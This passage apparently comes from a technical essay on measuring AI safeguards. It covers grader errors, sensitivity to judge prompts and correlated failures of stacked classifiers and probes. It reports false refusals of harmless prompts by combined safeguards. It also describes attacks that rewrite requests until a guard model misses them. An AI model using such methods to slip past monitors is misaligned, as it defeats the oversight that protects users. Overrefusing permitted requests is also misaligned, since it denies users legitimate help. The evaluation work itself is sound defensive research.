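With no examples in the prompt, most of the answers labeled harmful are actually harmless, so the check scores badly for correctly letting them through. As the examples make more of the answers truly harmful, the mislabeled ones make up a smaller share and the check seems to improve. A real grader seldom mistakes a plain refusal for a harmful answer, so the distortion would probably be smaller than this. Having people read all of the roughly 1,070 answers labeled harmful in the first column would remove most of it.

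The harmful answers that the grader misses are harder to deal with. If the grader and the check both miss the same disguised answers, those answers are left out of the recall calculation and recall looks too high. People therefore also need to read a sample of the answers that the grader labeled harmless. The grader has to read the conversation to label context-dependent answers, so a long or misleading conversation can affect it just as it affects a whole-exchange check.

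Missed answers also affect red-teaming results. If a grader missed 23.6% of harmful answers at random, a strategy that worked on all eight of Anthropic's questions would have a 71% chance of counting as a high-risk vulnerability and a 12% chance of being graded successful on all eight. Anthropic's grader uses different models and several calls per answer, so it may miss far fewer, but Cunningham and colleagues don't give its error rate.

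*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared four automated judges with human labels on answers that models gave under attack, and found the judges only slightly more accurate than guessing. But another automated judge had already called all 6,642 labeled answers harmful, so every harmless answer in the test was one that a judge had already misclassified. The four judges would probably do better on ordinary answers. The paper gives the share of harmful answers as 78%, but by its own counts (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless) the share is 22%.

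Those counts show the risk of searching many answers for a few harmful ones. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 times per request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful, so it also picks up answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for those mistakes and the lowest afterward.

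Even the wording of the grader's instructions can change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one model grade the same answers under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Ratings varied most for copyright requests. For chemical and biological requests, the range was only 4.3 percentage points, but that is large relative to the average rate of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate. A tester should choose the wording by checking it against human labels, then use the same wording for every number of examples in the prompt.

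Graders also sometimes refuse to grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader rated 167 of those harmful. Counting the refusals as harmless would have lowered the measured success of attacks by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards tested. The first grader gave different verdicts on 4.7% of repeated pairs. In the crossed experiment, refusals would probably become more common as examples made more answers harmful. The tester should count refusals separately and have a second grader or a person judge those answers.

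### Whether two checks miss the same answers

An operator who runs both kinds of check needs to know how often they fail together. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If one check misses 5% of harmful answers and the other misses 10%, 0.5% get past both when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). With a modest correlation of ρ = 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, roughly five times as many.

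In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published measurements of the extent to which safeguards fail together. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, including a guard model that checks prompts and answers, two probes, and two filters that look for unusual text. They used an automated search to attack each safeguard separately on the same 100 harmful requests.

The attacks tended to succeed on the same requests whichever safeguard they faced, mostly because some requests were easier to attack than others. Even with no safeguard, success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the attack, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation.

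That correlation can't serve as ρ, because the attack used different prompts against each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran all seven safeguards on a shared set of 800 prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them, while four of the others almost always let the model's own answer through unchanged. The failures of those four looked perfectly or almost perfectly correlated only because they so rarely intervened.

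Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the safeguards in combination. With the guard model removed, the other six let harmful answers through on 57% of requests. When the search attacked those six one at a time, it got past all of them on only 47% of requests. They conclude that the safeguards interact, so testing them separately makes a combination look stronger than it is.

Chance variation between runs of the attack may explain much of the gap. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. Given the correlation of 0.62 between runs, it would succeed in both of two runs on only about 67% of them. Counting only the requests on which the attack succeeds in two separate tests therefore gives a figure about 7 points too low, even with no safeguard. The gap was about the same for the pair of probes, which blocked nothing (75% against 67%).

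The finding on false refusals is firmer, because the harmless prompts were the same in every test. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, they refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. When run together, they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards changed the text that the model received, and their combined changes led to new refusals. Two checks that only read and score text shouldn't interact in this way.

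The guard model's results depended heavily on the attack. It let harmful answers through on 3% of requests under the first attack and 19% under a second, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts and rewrote the request itself until it looked harmless to the guard. So an overlap measured under one attack may not hold under another.

None of these pairs combined an output-only check with a whole-exchange one, so ρ for that combination is unknown. The tester could estimate it from the crossed experiment by counting the answers that both the first and third copies missed at each number of examples. Copies of one model trained on the same exchanges probably share more mistakes than checks built separately, so the estimate may be too pessimistic for other pairs. The tester should then have people attack the two checks together, because an attacker who faces both will look for answers that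 pass both.
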